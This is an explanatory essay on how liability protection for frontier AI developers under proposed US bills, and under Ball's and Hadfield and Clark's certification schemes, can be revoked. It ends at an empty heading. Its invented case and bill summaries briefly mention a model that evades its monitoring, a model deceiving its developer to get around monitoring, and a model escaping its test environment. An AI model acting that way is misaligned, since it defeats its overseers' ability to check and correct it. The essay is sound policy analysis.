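# Withdrawing liability protection from AI developers that break the terms

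## What liability protection is and how it can be lost

Liability protection is any legal rule that makes it harder, or impossible, for an injured person to win damages from the party responsible for the injury. Legislators in several American states and in Congress have proposed such protection for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. To qualify under most of the proposals, a developer has to pass an outside assessment, publish safety documents or disclose the dangers it finds. Lawyers call this kind of conditional protection a safe harbor. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the usual bargain. A company opts in to certification by an independent body, shows that it meets a heightened standard of care in some area of risk, such as children's safety, and gets protection from some liability. What happens when the developer breaks the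 terms and someone is injured in the meantime?

This is mainly a design question, because the leading proposals have not become law in this form. California's SB 813 did not pass in the 2025 session. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor of the U.S. House by mid-September 2026.

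### How an injured person sues

Tort law, the rules under which one private party recovers money from another for harm, governs most lawsuits over injuries. In the United States, it is mostly state law. The injured person usually starts with a negligence claim and has to prove that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. California's civil code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of the certification bill, uses that rule as its baseline.

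Product liability is often strict, meaning that a plaintiff who proves that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury can win however careful the manufacturer was. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) traces strict liability to the 1960s, when the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, wrote it into its restatement of tort law and most states followed within a few years. Defendants may dispute that an AI model is a product, which is one reason the argument over AI liability so often returns to negligence.

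Some proposals would change the law in plaintiffs' favor. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model acted on its own. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability protection instead favors developers, and much of its value to them lies outside the courtroom. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, as Ball notes, and a rule that lets a judge throw out a claim early will also lower the price of settling it.

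### What a developer gains

A rebuttable presumption is usually the mildest form of protection. The court assumes something in the developer's favor, such as due care, until the other side brings evidence against it. After amendments its author agreed to, SB 813 would give the developer of a certified model a presumption that admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome. That gives the developer rather little, because a negligence plaintiff has to bring evidence of carelessness anyway. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, also uses the term "rebuttable presumption", but its version comes close to immunity with exceptions. A plaintiff could rebut it only with clear and convincing evidence (a higher standard than "more likely than not") that the defendant had committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct, which do not include ordinary carelessness, and that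 the misconduct had caused the injury.

An affirmative defense defeats a claim, even an otherwise good one, if the developer can prove a particular fact. Under the first version of SB 813, the developer had to prove only that the model or application was certified at the time of the injuries, which is easy to prove. The defense covered all claims except those of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the result as near total immunity and gave an example. A company buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer.

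A damages cap lets a claim proceed but limits the sum that can be recovered. Many states already cap punitive damages and damages for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering. One of the options Ball sets out for AI is a threshold, which has nearly the opposite effect. A developer would have a full safe harbor for incidents below, say, $500 million in property damage, and only a rebuttable presumption or no protection above that line. The developer could therefore still be held liable for a disaster, whereas a cap would spare it part of the cost.

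Full immunity defeats a lawsuit even if the plaintiff can prove the developer was careless. The U.S. Senate's *Rise Act*, a bill on professional uses of AI, offers a version called "conditional immunity from civil liability". The objection to immunity is that victims bear losses they did not cause and developers have less reason to be careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected any liability exemption for AI labs (Bracken, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026).

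Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, differs from all of these because it normally covers every developer in the field, honest or not. There is no certificate to take away, so a developer that cheats keeps the benefit unless Congress has written a condition into the statute. Because most tort law is state law, a broad enough federal statute could remove the plaintiff's claim altogether, but a narrower one would not. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would stop states from placing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable laws. An ordinary negligence suit would presumably survive. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override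 state AI laws and create a federal duty of care.

Ball would shield developers only from suits over misuse by customers, as when a fraudster uses a model to rob someone and the victim sues the company that built it. The shield would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, including wrongs against outsiders by a model that escapes its test environment. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a separate White House recommendation to go easier on companies that report incidents, which concerns penalties from regulators rather than suits by victims.

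### Two levels of withdrawal

Under the certification proposals, a developer's protection depends on two approvals. A government body licenses a private certifier, which then certifies developers or their models. The California bill calls the certifier a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), while the Ohio bill and the FRONTIER Act call it an independent verification organization (IVO). The FRONTIER Act would not offer liability protection in return for certification. It would instead require the largest developers to retain a licensed certifier or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

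The government can withdraw a certifier's license, and the certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate, which the bills call decertification. A certifier loses its license over its own failings, such as growing too close to the industry or using outdated methods, and the developers it certified may have had no part in them. A developer loses its certificate because it or its model has not met the certifier's requirements.

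Ball deliberately ties a company's liability protection to its certifier's license. If the government revokes the license, every company under that certifier loses its protection at once. Suppose companies A and B both choose certifier C because it is known to be lenient, and B's poorly supervised models then cause a major harm. The government can revoke C's license, and A loses its protection along with B. That risk should discourage companies from choosing a lax certifier. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt tool and intends it only for serious misconduct. (Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it.) If a statute leaves out this link, a court would have to decide whether a company's certificate survives when its certifier loses its license.

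A drafter also has to decide what the certificate covers. The original text of SB 813 was unclear on whether certifiers would approve companies or models, and the amendments specified models. Ball prefers companies, arguing that developers now update their models almost weekly and that a company is a more stable target for supervision. A developer that hid a danger in one model would clearly be in breach of a company-wide certificate, but if its certificate covered only a different model, it could argue that the hidden danger had nothing to do with the approval.

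### Four ways protection ends

Protection can expire. Under SB 813, a certifier's designation would have lasted three years, after which it had to apply again, and each certifier's plan would have set how long a model's certificate lasted. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would stop applying altogether once the federal government set overlapping requirements. Because expiry involves no finding of fault, it is easy to carry out but of little use against a developer that cheats partway through the term.

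A built-in condition is a term in the original grant that ends or denies protection when someone proves a stated fact. The Illinois bill's protection depends on the developer publishing safety reports and not acting intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Ball's safe harbor does not apply to a developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the victim's lawyer proves the fact in the victim's own lawsuit, the protection fails in that lawsuit without any official having to revoke it, even if the certificate is still in force.

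Revocation requires a decision by the certifier or the government. It is ordinarily prospective, meaning that it removes protection only for events after the withdrawal.

A clawback removes protection for events that happened while the protection appeared to be in force. In its strongest form, the law treats the certificate as void from the beginning, usually because the developer obtained it with false information. A built-in condition can also expose a developer to a suit over something it did while certified, but the developer knew from the first day which facts would end its protection. A clawback that the grant never mentioned gives no such warning and changes the consequences of conduct that is already over.

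### An invented case

Suppose a licensed certifier certifies a developer in January 2028, and its rules require the developer to disclose newly discovered risks. The table lists the later events. Assume also that the June injuries are of a kind the protection covers, since otherwise the developer would have no protection to lose.

| Date | Event | Result for the June victims if this date is decisive |
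|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | The developer receives its certificate | Protection holds if the developer told the certifier the truth |
| March 2028 | An internal test shows that an unreleased model can evade its monitoring; the developer does not report it | Protection has already ended by June |
| June 2028 | Third parties suffer harm | Protection holds, because the certificate is in force |
| October 2028 | The test comes to light | Protection holds for June and ends from October |
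| December 2028 | The certifier withdraws the certificate | Protection holds for June and ends from December |
| February 2029 | The victims sue | No protection, because the developer has no certificate |

The silence in March is realistic. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after their systems misbehave. Governments are pressing for more disclosure. A White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. But a worrying result in an internal test may not count as an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a "critical safety incident", but excludes deception that appears in an evaluation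 designed to elicit it. The March test could fall within that exception. The bill separately requires large developers to report catastrophic risk, including risk from models in internal use, and the developer might have to report the finding under that duty. Whether the developer broke the terms in March therefore depends on definitions the drafter chose years earlier.

Both the California and the Ohio bills tie protection to the date of the injury. The developer therefore starts from a strong position, since its certificate was valid in June and the December withdrawal is not retroactive. Under SB 813 as amended, the victims could still offer the March test as evidence against the presumption of due care. The Ohio bill adds built-in conditions, one of which concerns failure to disclose newly identified risks, so a developer that gained the presumption by being certified in June may lose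 it for not disclosing the March test. The victims would also have to show that this failure caused their injuries, which could be hard if the test concerned an unreleased model and the harm came through a product already on the market.

A rule based on the date of the lawsuit would be simplest for these victims, but it would have odd results. A developer whose certificate had merely expired would lose its protection for earlier events, and one that had no certificate at the time of an accident could gain protection by obtaining one before the injured person sued.

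If the injuries happen in November 2028, the developer looks worse. The test is public by then, but the certificate has another month to run, so a rule tied to the injury date still protects the developer. Opponents of SB 813 raised this problem in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. They objected that the original defense would have held even after the attorney general had acted against the certifier and the certifier had begun to decertify the developer. If the injuries happen in January 2029, prospective revocation is enough because the certificate is no longer in force.

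The most important date for the claim that the protection was void from the beginning is January 2028, when the developer received its certificate. On the facts as given, the claim looks weak because the developer had not yet run the test when it applied, so it may have told the certifier nothing false. If it had run the same test in December 2027 and kept quiet to obtain the certificate, the June victims could argue that the protection had never been valid.

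## How the AI bills would take protection away

The June 2028 victims in the invented case would fare differently under each of the four main AI bills compared here (California's SB 813, the federal RISE Act, Illinois's SB 3444 and the FRONTIER Act). The outcome often depends on which date the drafter chose. None of the bills contains a clawback. Where the developer does lose its protection for June because of a hidden risk, it does so under a condition that was in the bill's text from the start.

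### Protection that depends on a certificate

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), in its text of March 26, 2025, offered any defendant an affirmative defense if the model or application was certified "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries", except against claims of intentional misconduct. The certificate was in force in June, so the developer has its defense. The victims' best hope is the exception, since the developer chose to keep quiet about the March test, but that probably isn't enough. Their natural claim is that the developer was careless and that its product hurt them, and deliberately withholding something from the certifier does not turn this into a claim of intentional harm. They would have to base the lawsuit on the concealment and show that it injured them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called intentional misconduct "an extremely high bar".

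The developer may not even have broken the terms. The bill itself did not require developers to disclose risks. Each would-be certifier had to submit a plan to the attorney general, which had to cover how it would make developers disclose the risks they detected, their incident reports and their mitigation efforts, as well as the "remediation of postcertification noncompliance". The attorney general could reject an inadequate plan but not modify one. The certifier would therefore have decided whether developers had to report an internal test on an unreleased model, and how long a developer in breach could keep its certificate while it fixed the problem.

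Sen. Jerry McNerney's bill required a certifier to decertify a model that failed its requirements. In 2025, his office presented revocation as the consequence for developers that fell short of the standards. But the bill set no deadline for decertifying and had no rule for people hurt before the certifier acted.

The attorney general's own power to revoke stopped at the certifier. There were five grounds for revoking a designation:

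- the certifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the certifier systematically failed to follow its plan;
- a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- a model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

A developer's lies to an honest certifier are not on the list. If the June injuries were bad enough, they might satisfy the fifth ground, and the attorney general could then act against the certifier months before anyone learned of the March test. The effect on the developer is unclear, because the bill had no rule for certificates whose issuer later lost its designation. The fifth ground also gave certifiers a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a certificate after an accident, since doing so would help document the case against them.

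The amendments McNerney accepted in April 2025 replaced the defense with the rebuttable presumption of due care. Only developers would benefit, so a company that put certified driving software on the road despite known faults would have had to defend itself without the presumption. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that the date of injury still counted and that the five grounds for revoking a certifier stayed the same.

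The biggest change was in how protection could end. Once the June victims showed the judge the March test, it would not matter that the test came to light only in October or that the certifier waited until December. The judge might still find that a test of an unreleased model has little to do with the care the developer took over the product that hurt the victims, and they would then need other evidence of carelessness. Withdrawing the certificate would hardly change such a case, because the presumption was so weak. The presumption would also have cost the courts money. The Appropriations Committee thought it could make proceedings more complex, and put the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500.

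### What California enacted

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, seems to have expected some protection to survive. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios in October 2025 that the next version would change the type of legal protection companies got for taking part. But the version of January 5, 2026 had none. The Senate's floor analysis of that version lists a new state commission, certifiers renamed as IVOs, and a duty to decertify models that fall short, but no protection from lawsuits. TechNet, a trade association that had also opposed the 2025 version, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The successive digests collected by CalMatters show that the bill first offered the affirmative defense, then the presumption, and then neither.

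By the summer, the bill had become a voluntary scheme of audit standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed an even slimmer version on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

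The signed text of SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will designate IVOs, which are now auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. The law gives IVOs no power to certify or decertify models, so the only status the state can withdraw is an auditor's designation. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating that designation, taking account of material misrepresentations by the auditor in its application, audit reports or required disclosures. The procedures must also take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. SB 813 contains no penalty for a developer that misleads its auditor.

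One sentence covers lawsuits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. It makes the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Consumer Attorneys of California had wanted something close to this in 2025, when they argued that companies could already cite compliance with good standards as evidence of care.

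Suppose an IVO audits the developer in January 2028. When the June victims sue, the developer offers the audit as evidence that it was careful, and the victims answer with the March test. The judge or jury weighs the two. If the developer had run the test in December 2027 and kept it from the auditor, the victims could argue that the audit deserves little weight because it was based on incomplete information, or that it did not follow the standard at all. The victims might also rely on the audit themselves, because the sentence refers to an audit that someone has performed, whatever its result, and does not limit its use to the defendant.

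California avoided the problem of withdrawing protection by not granting any, so the hidden test can count against the developer without an official revoking anything. The drawback, for those who wanted a bargain with developers, is that the law gives developers much less reason to invite an auditor.

### Protection that depends on published documents

Under the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, a developer would earn protection mainly by publishing documents about its model. Neither bill uses certifiers. If someone sued, a judge would decide whether the developer had met the conditions.

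The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, covers errors by an AI product that a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses in serving a client. Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card, a technical document on matters such as training data, testing, intended uses and limitations. It must also publish the model specification, the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any system prompt that users cannot see. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. A developer that does all this is immune from civil liability for the errors, and the immunity overrides state law. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill, denied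 in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that it created blanket immunity for AI.

After deployment, the developer has 30 days to update its documents whenever it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if the missed update proximately causes a harm that occurs after the deadline, meaning that the link between the two is close enough to justify liability.

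Suppose the June victims in the invented case are patients whose doctors used the developer's product. The March test concerned an unreleased model, so it probably revealed no failure mode "affecting" the doctors' product, and the developer remains immune. If the developer instead ran the test on the doctors' product, on March 10, the update is due by April 9. This rule doesn't help a patient injured on April 1, even if the developer has already decided to hide the result. A patient injured in June may get past the immunity, but has to prove that the missing update caused the injury, perhaps by showing that the doctor read the documents and would have stopped using the product. The dates in October and December are irrelevant because there is no certificate to withdraw.

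The text does not make clear how much immunity the developer loses. Read literally, it removes a developer's immunity for a product once a missed update has caused "a harm", so one proven case might expose the developer to every other claim about that product. On a narrower reading, the developer loses immunity only for harm that the missed update caused. This reading fits the causation requirement better.

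Concealment before deployment has harsher consequences. A developer that knew of a failure mode and left it out of the documentation for professionals did not meet the original conditions. It arguably never had immunity, in which case victims need not wait out the 30 days or prove that the omission caused their injury. Whenever the concealment took place, the immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and withholding a dangerous test result may count as either. State-law claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation also survive.

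Congress has shown little interest in the bill. AIP's bill tracker page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction on June 12, 2025. Its planned effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), dealt with much larger disasters. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm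 if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at the time of release.

Suppose the developer released its model in January 2028 with the proper documents, and the June disaster was large enough to count. The developer's silence in March would not break any condition. Its protocol had to describe how it would monitor for critical harm after release, but it had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". The victims' only remaining argument would be that the developer recklessly caused the harm. General recklessness about safety would not be enough, so they would have to connect the hidden test to the disaster. The text leaves unclear which side would have to prove recklessness or its absence.

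The result would be different if the alarming test came in December 2027, when the developer was about to release the model. The transparency report had to summarize the results of the developer's risk assessments and the steps it had taken to address the risks. A developer that left out the alarming result would not have met this requirement, and would have had no protection in June or at any other time. It might reply that the bill required only a summary and allowed redactions for security and trade secrets. It could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated, but an alarming test would make that claim hard to defend.

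The alternative routes to compliance would have made the protection harder to lose. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The text had no provision for a developer that agreed to the European requirements and then ignored them. It also deemed developers that used either route to have complied with the whole subsection that granted the protection, including the condition about intent and recklessness. A court would probably not read the bill as protecting a developer that caused a disaster on purpose, but the wording would let a developer argue that it did.

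A developer that took the federal route had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that its agreement met the requirements. A materially false statement or omission in that filing would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty for the violation and did not make it a reason to lose protection. The filing also covered only the federal agreement, so the developer could have hidden the March test without putting anything false in the filing.

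PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a notable shift for a company that had largely been defending itself against restrictive bills. The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official history shows that the committee deadline was extended three times before the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. Illinois adopted a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, and injured people cannot sue for a violation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The lack of a right to sue under one statute does not in itself affect an ordinary negligence claim, so it is different from liability protection.

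### Protection for the certifier only

The immunity clause in the FRONTIER Act protects certifiers but not developers, so the June victims could still sue the developer for negligence.

The U.S. House text makes an IVO immune from all claims for loss from a catastrophic risk of a model it has assessed, if it held a license "at the time of the assessment". A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The sole exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, so people who lost only property cannot sue it. The person suing must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and cannot demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. As a matter of law, an IVO that acted consistently with its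 obligations has not committed willful misconduct.

If an IVO assesses the developer in January 2028 and the government revokes the IVO's license in September, the IVO stays immune for the June injuries. It would stay immune even if the disaster came in 2030, because it held a license when it made the assessment. The California bill of March 2025 required the certificate to be in force on the day someone got hurt, but this immunity can outlast the license by years. An IVO has to report at least every six months, so a court might have to decide which assessment counts. The clause has no exception for an IVO that obtained its license with a misleading plan.

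However, the IVO would lose its license for a misleading plan. The California attorney general could have chosen whether to revoke a certifier's designation. The FRONTIER Act would require a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to revoke a license after making any of at least six findings. Four of these closely follow the California grounds: a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, lost independence and obsolete methods. The fifth is that the IVO failed to comply with its duties under the act. The sixth is that models the IVO verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, meaning that their expected benefits do not outweigh their catastrophic risks.

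An IVO can avoid the sixth finding by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to carry out the fix was to blame. An IVO that the developer deceived can't use this defense, because it could not have identified the problem if it never heard of the March test. On a literal reading, the IVO could lose its license over a risk that the developer hid. That might make IVOs investigate more thoroughly, but it is odd to penalize an IVO for the developer's deception.

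The fines for failing to retain an IVO would also apply to a developer that makes a material misrepresentation or omission in its written response to an assessment. The developer would have to give the IVO the records it reasonably needs, but only "upon request". If the IVO did not know to ask for the March test, the developer might not have broken that duty by keeping quiet. Keeping quiet is more likely to break the separate duty to report risks from internal use to the government, normally every three months.

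The act has no certificate to withdraw, and the nearest equivalent is a supplemental report. An IVO has to submit one within seven days of determining any of the following:

- an earlier finding that the developer was achieving acceptable risk mitigation is no longer valid;
- the fixes it recommended would no longer be adequate;
- a statement the developer made in response to an assessment is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

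The report goes to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has seven days to describe what it will do, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 21 days of receiving the report, the developer has to send the under secretary its response and the IVO's opinion. If the IVO concludes that the risk is catastrophic and imminent, it must also refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could issue an emergency order restricting the model.

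The seven days start when the IVO makes its determination, not when the March test comes to light in October 2028, and the bill sets no deadline for the determination. The report would not change anyone's liability for June, because the developer never had protection and the IVO keeps its protection. The report could be valuable evidence for the victims if they can get it. Developers have to publish redacted copies of regular assessment reports but not of supplemental ones, and the copy in the government's files would probably be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The victims would most likely have to demand the report from the developer in their own lawsuit.

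### The clauses compared

None of these bills would let a government official take protection away from a developer directly. The 2025 versions of SB 813 gave a private certifier the power to decertify, and under the RISE Act and SB 3444 a developer's protection could be challenged only in court, after someone had been hurt. The table assumes injuries of the kind each bill covers.

| Bill | What is protected | Which date counts | What ends protection | Who decides | Is the past reached? |
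|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Any defendant, against claims over a certified model | Date of injury | Decertification or expiry; the defense never covers intentional misconduct | The certifier; a court on intentional misconduct | No. The June victims lose unless they can prove intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Developers, through a presumption of reasonable care | Date of injury | Decertification or expiry; contrary evidence in the lawsuit | The certifier; a court on the evidence | Decertification does not reach it, but evidence of earlier carelessness can defeat the presumption |
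| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | No one; an audit is only evidence | None | There is no protection to end | A court weighs the audit | The question does not arise |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Developers, against claims over errors in professional use | Deployment for the first documents; 30 days after a new version or discovery for updates | Inadequate documents at deployment; a missed update that causes later harm; recklessness or willful misconduct | A court | A missed update exposes the developer only for harm after the deadline; inadequate original documents may mean it never had immunity |
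| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Developers, against claims over critical harms | Release of the model | Inadequate documents or a breach of the protocol before release; intent or recklessness; overlapping federal rules | A court | Concealment before release can defeat protection from the start; later silence matters only as evidence of recklessness |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Certifiers only, against claims over catastrophic harm | Date of the assessment | Willful misconduct; loss of the license, for later assessments only | A court on misconduct; the under secretary on the license | No. Revocation leaves immunity for earlier assessments in place |

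## The case for protection that can be revoked

Governments want to know what frontier developers find in their own tests, but developers have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away. Supporters of a revocable shield think legislators can get access by offering liability protection in return. The protection costs the treasury very little, developers value it, and a developer that can lose it has a reason to keep cooperating after it is certified. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes the argument for using private assessors, which is that they work closer to the technology than any agency does and that rules fixed in advance soon fall behind it. The idea also attracts people who distrust regulation. *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, welcomed the 2025 bill as a possible alternative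 to heavy-handed rules, though it warned against giving private certifiers coercive power.

California's experience suggests that it is hard to get oversight just by requiring it. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any audit requirement for AI, despite several attempts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Early versions of SB 53, the state's frontier transparency law, and SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, would have required companies to undergo independent audits, but the final laws did not. The committee suspected that the obstacle was a lack of trustworthy auditors. It quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". A liability shield would create demand for auditors, but it would not solve the problem of identifying trustworthy ones.

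### Ball's bargain

Ball's 2025 framework sets out the terms most fully. A government commission would license certifiers, which would write technical standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Participating developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse of their systems unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could withdraw that protection for noncompliance. The commission could revoke the license of a negligent certifier, for example one that ignored a developer's breaches. It could also investigate certifiers and developers, but Ball would deny it broad rulemaking powers, to guard against mission creep and political interference.

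Ball argues that the public should give up its right to sue because lawsuits are a poor way to control misuse. If a fraudster robs people over the telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become the same kind of platform. Liability for negligence depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to say which misuse a developer could not have foreseen. Ball imagines a world of apelike humans in which someone finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence and starts selling the water, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone does with intelligence from then on.

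The comparison with the phone company is weaker than it looks, because a phone company can do little to stop a fraudulent call in progress, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse a request and can watch for suspicious use. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If so, the developer is often best placed to prevent the harm, which is a standard reason for holding someone liable.

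Ball's practical complaints are harder to dismiss. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. When the Chinese startup Monica released an agent called Manus, which ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed, whether or not it was at fault. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order accidents raised the issues. Ball also points out that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, against an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine program pays victims out of a fund, and Ball's framework does not create one. Someone defrauded with the help of a certified model could sue only the fraudster, who may be impossible to find.

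In exchange, the public would get oversight before anyone is hurt. The certifier would examine even the models that a company uses only internally. Participation is voluntary, so developers that would rather face lawsuits without the protection could stay out, and Ball regards their choice as a market test of the two systems. It is only a partial test, because the people who might be injured would have no say in that choice.

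Losing a certificate could also hurt a developer outside the courtroom. Ball expects frontier developers to depend on their reputations when they sell automation to companies in regulated industries, and thinks certification may matter more to them than an ordinary government fine. A bank, for example, may not want to explain to its regulator why a system it bought has lost its certificate.

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has been less committed to the shield than Ball. Fathom's *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate* says that a state "could choose" to add tort protection to a voluntary seal of approval, and that the general argument holds "no matter the exact carrot". By 2026, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* described the reward as a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Connecticut has since enacted a similar pilot. According to AI Frontiers,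 the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

This flexibility makes the scheme easier to pass but somewhat weakens the threat of revocation. A developer that would lose only a piece of favorable evidence will not change its behavior much to keep it. Supporters therefore have to persuade legislators to grant a shield that developers would fear losing. California's legislators considered one in 2025, but weakened it and then dropped it.

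### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of the design from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). In their design, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. The regulators then compete for clients.

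Hadfield and Clark's proposal differs from Ball's framework mainly in that companies would have to take part. To address the risk that frontier models help someone make a biological weapon, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would judge whether each testing company's methods justified high confidence that non-state attackers could not get useful help from the model. Developers would get no liability shield in return, because they would need no incentive to join.

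Hadfield and Clark's case for revocation concerns private regulators, which are tempted to go easy on the companies that pay them. The government could suspend a regulator's license, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Hadfield and Clark think overseeing regulators could be easier than regulating an industry directly, because officials would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. But they insist that for the threat to be realistic, officials need the expertise to measure results, and clients need other regulators they can easily switch to.

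Frontier AI may not meet the last requirement. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market of regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. If a handful of developers supported two or three certifiers, revoking one license could leave much of the industry without a certifier. Under Ball's rule, that certifier's clients would also lose their liability protection the same day. The commission would face heavy pressure not to revoke the license, and a certifier that expected this would be less afraid of losing it.

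*Both eyes open* (2023) models how populations of AI companies and private regulators adapt to one another when a government sets the regulators' incentives. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior works badly, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators are looking and the regulators lose their reason to improve. It works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money from any that miss something they should have caught. The threat of losing a license for negligence works in a similar way. But the model assumes a government strong enough to make every company use a regulator, so the result may not carry over to a voluntary scheme.

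Two failures worry Hadfield and Clark in particular. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check its work. The first example counts against the FRONTIER Act's immunity for certifiers, although that bill would at least put them under a federal licensing authority. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that their model can create the political will to use a power of revocation.

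### Whether oversight has to be bought

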